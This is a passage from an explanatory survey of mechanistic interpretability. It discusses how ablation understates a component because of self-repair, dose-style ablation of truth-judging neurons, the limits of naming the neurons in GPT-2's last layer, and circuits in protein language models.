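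### Ablations that understate a component

Ablation has its own weakness, because later parts of a model can partly make up for what a researcher removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3, and the ablation result alone underestimates the head's direct contribution.

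Some of this compensation involves no other component. If removing a head makes the residual stream vector shorter, the rescaling before the unembedding enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to this rescaling. Another part comes from small sets of MLP neurons that vary from prompt to prompt. The amount of compensation also varies widely, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect, and they doubt that it has a single explanation.

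*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies how four language models judge statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron, number 11065 in layer 18, accounts for 53% of the model's preference for the right verdict. In each of the other three models, a pair of neurons accounts for a similar share.

Instead of just removing such a core neuron, they set it to a series of values. They call the setting $\lambda$. It is 1 at the neuron's normal activation, −1 at its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. If a later neuron switched on only when the core neuron failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. They found a straight line instead:

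$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $E$ is the later neuron's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neuron, and $\gamma$ is a constant. Take a neuron with an own part of 0.5 and $\gamma = -1$. In the normal model it contributes −0.5, so it works against the verdict. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes 0.5. The model has regained one unit, but the neuron has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there.

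Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and similar directions. Of these, 68 had a clear slope; 52 were such counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the core neuron. The lines also predicted most of the variation at settings not used to fit them, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. The proportion of counterweights probably doesn't carry over to neurons in general, since they tested only directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

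The same scale shows a problem with setting neurons to zero. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The halfway point is 4, so setting the neuron to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -4$ for the true statement, a much larger change than swapping the two activations. For the false statement it corresponds to $\lambda = 4$, which strengthens the signal the researcher wanted to remove.

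Compensation is less of a worry for the agreement circuit, because completeness would have stayed well above 0 if the remaining neurons could restore the preference for the right verb.

### How much of a layer researchers can name

A circuit for one task covers a tiny part of a model. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tried to describe all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small and could name 27. Seven of them fire on most ordinary text, and the other 20 become active together, in varying combinations, when the next word is hard to predict. Neuron 737, for example, detects paragraph boundaries. Balogh classes the remaining neurons (about 3,040) as entangled.

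The names describe when the neurons fire better than they describe what the neurons do for the model. Zeroing all 20 neurons in the second group raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by only 2.1%. Five of them produce over half of the layer's output by size when they are active, but zeroing those five raised perplexity by only 0.2%. Whether a neuron counts as "entangled" also depends on the method. The circuit that Haider and colleagues found for comparing years includes 420 neurons from this layer, so at least 393 of the entangled neurons help with a task that researchers can describe. Balogh studied one model on one kind of text, and found no similar structure in the earlier layers.

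*Induction Meets Biology* reports a more favorable result. It studies how protein models fill in a hidden amino acid, one of the building blocks of a protein, when a similar stretch occurs elsewhere in the sequence. In one model, ESM-3, the circuit for this task kept most of its performance with only about 3% of the neurons in each of its MLP layers.

The hypotheses about these neurons came from biochemistry, much as those for the addition task came from waves. The researchers listed properties such as "is glycine", "belongs to a group of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution" and "lies inside a repeat", and matched each neuron with the property it detects best. Almost all the neurons detected their matched property far better than chance, and the matches were closest in the early layers. Neurons for repeats appeared in the middle and later layers, where they often lowered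 the probability of the right answer.
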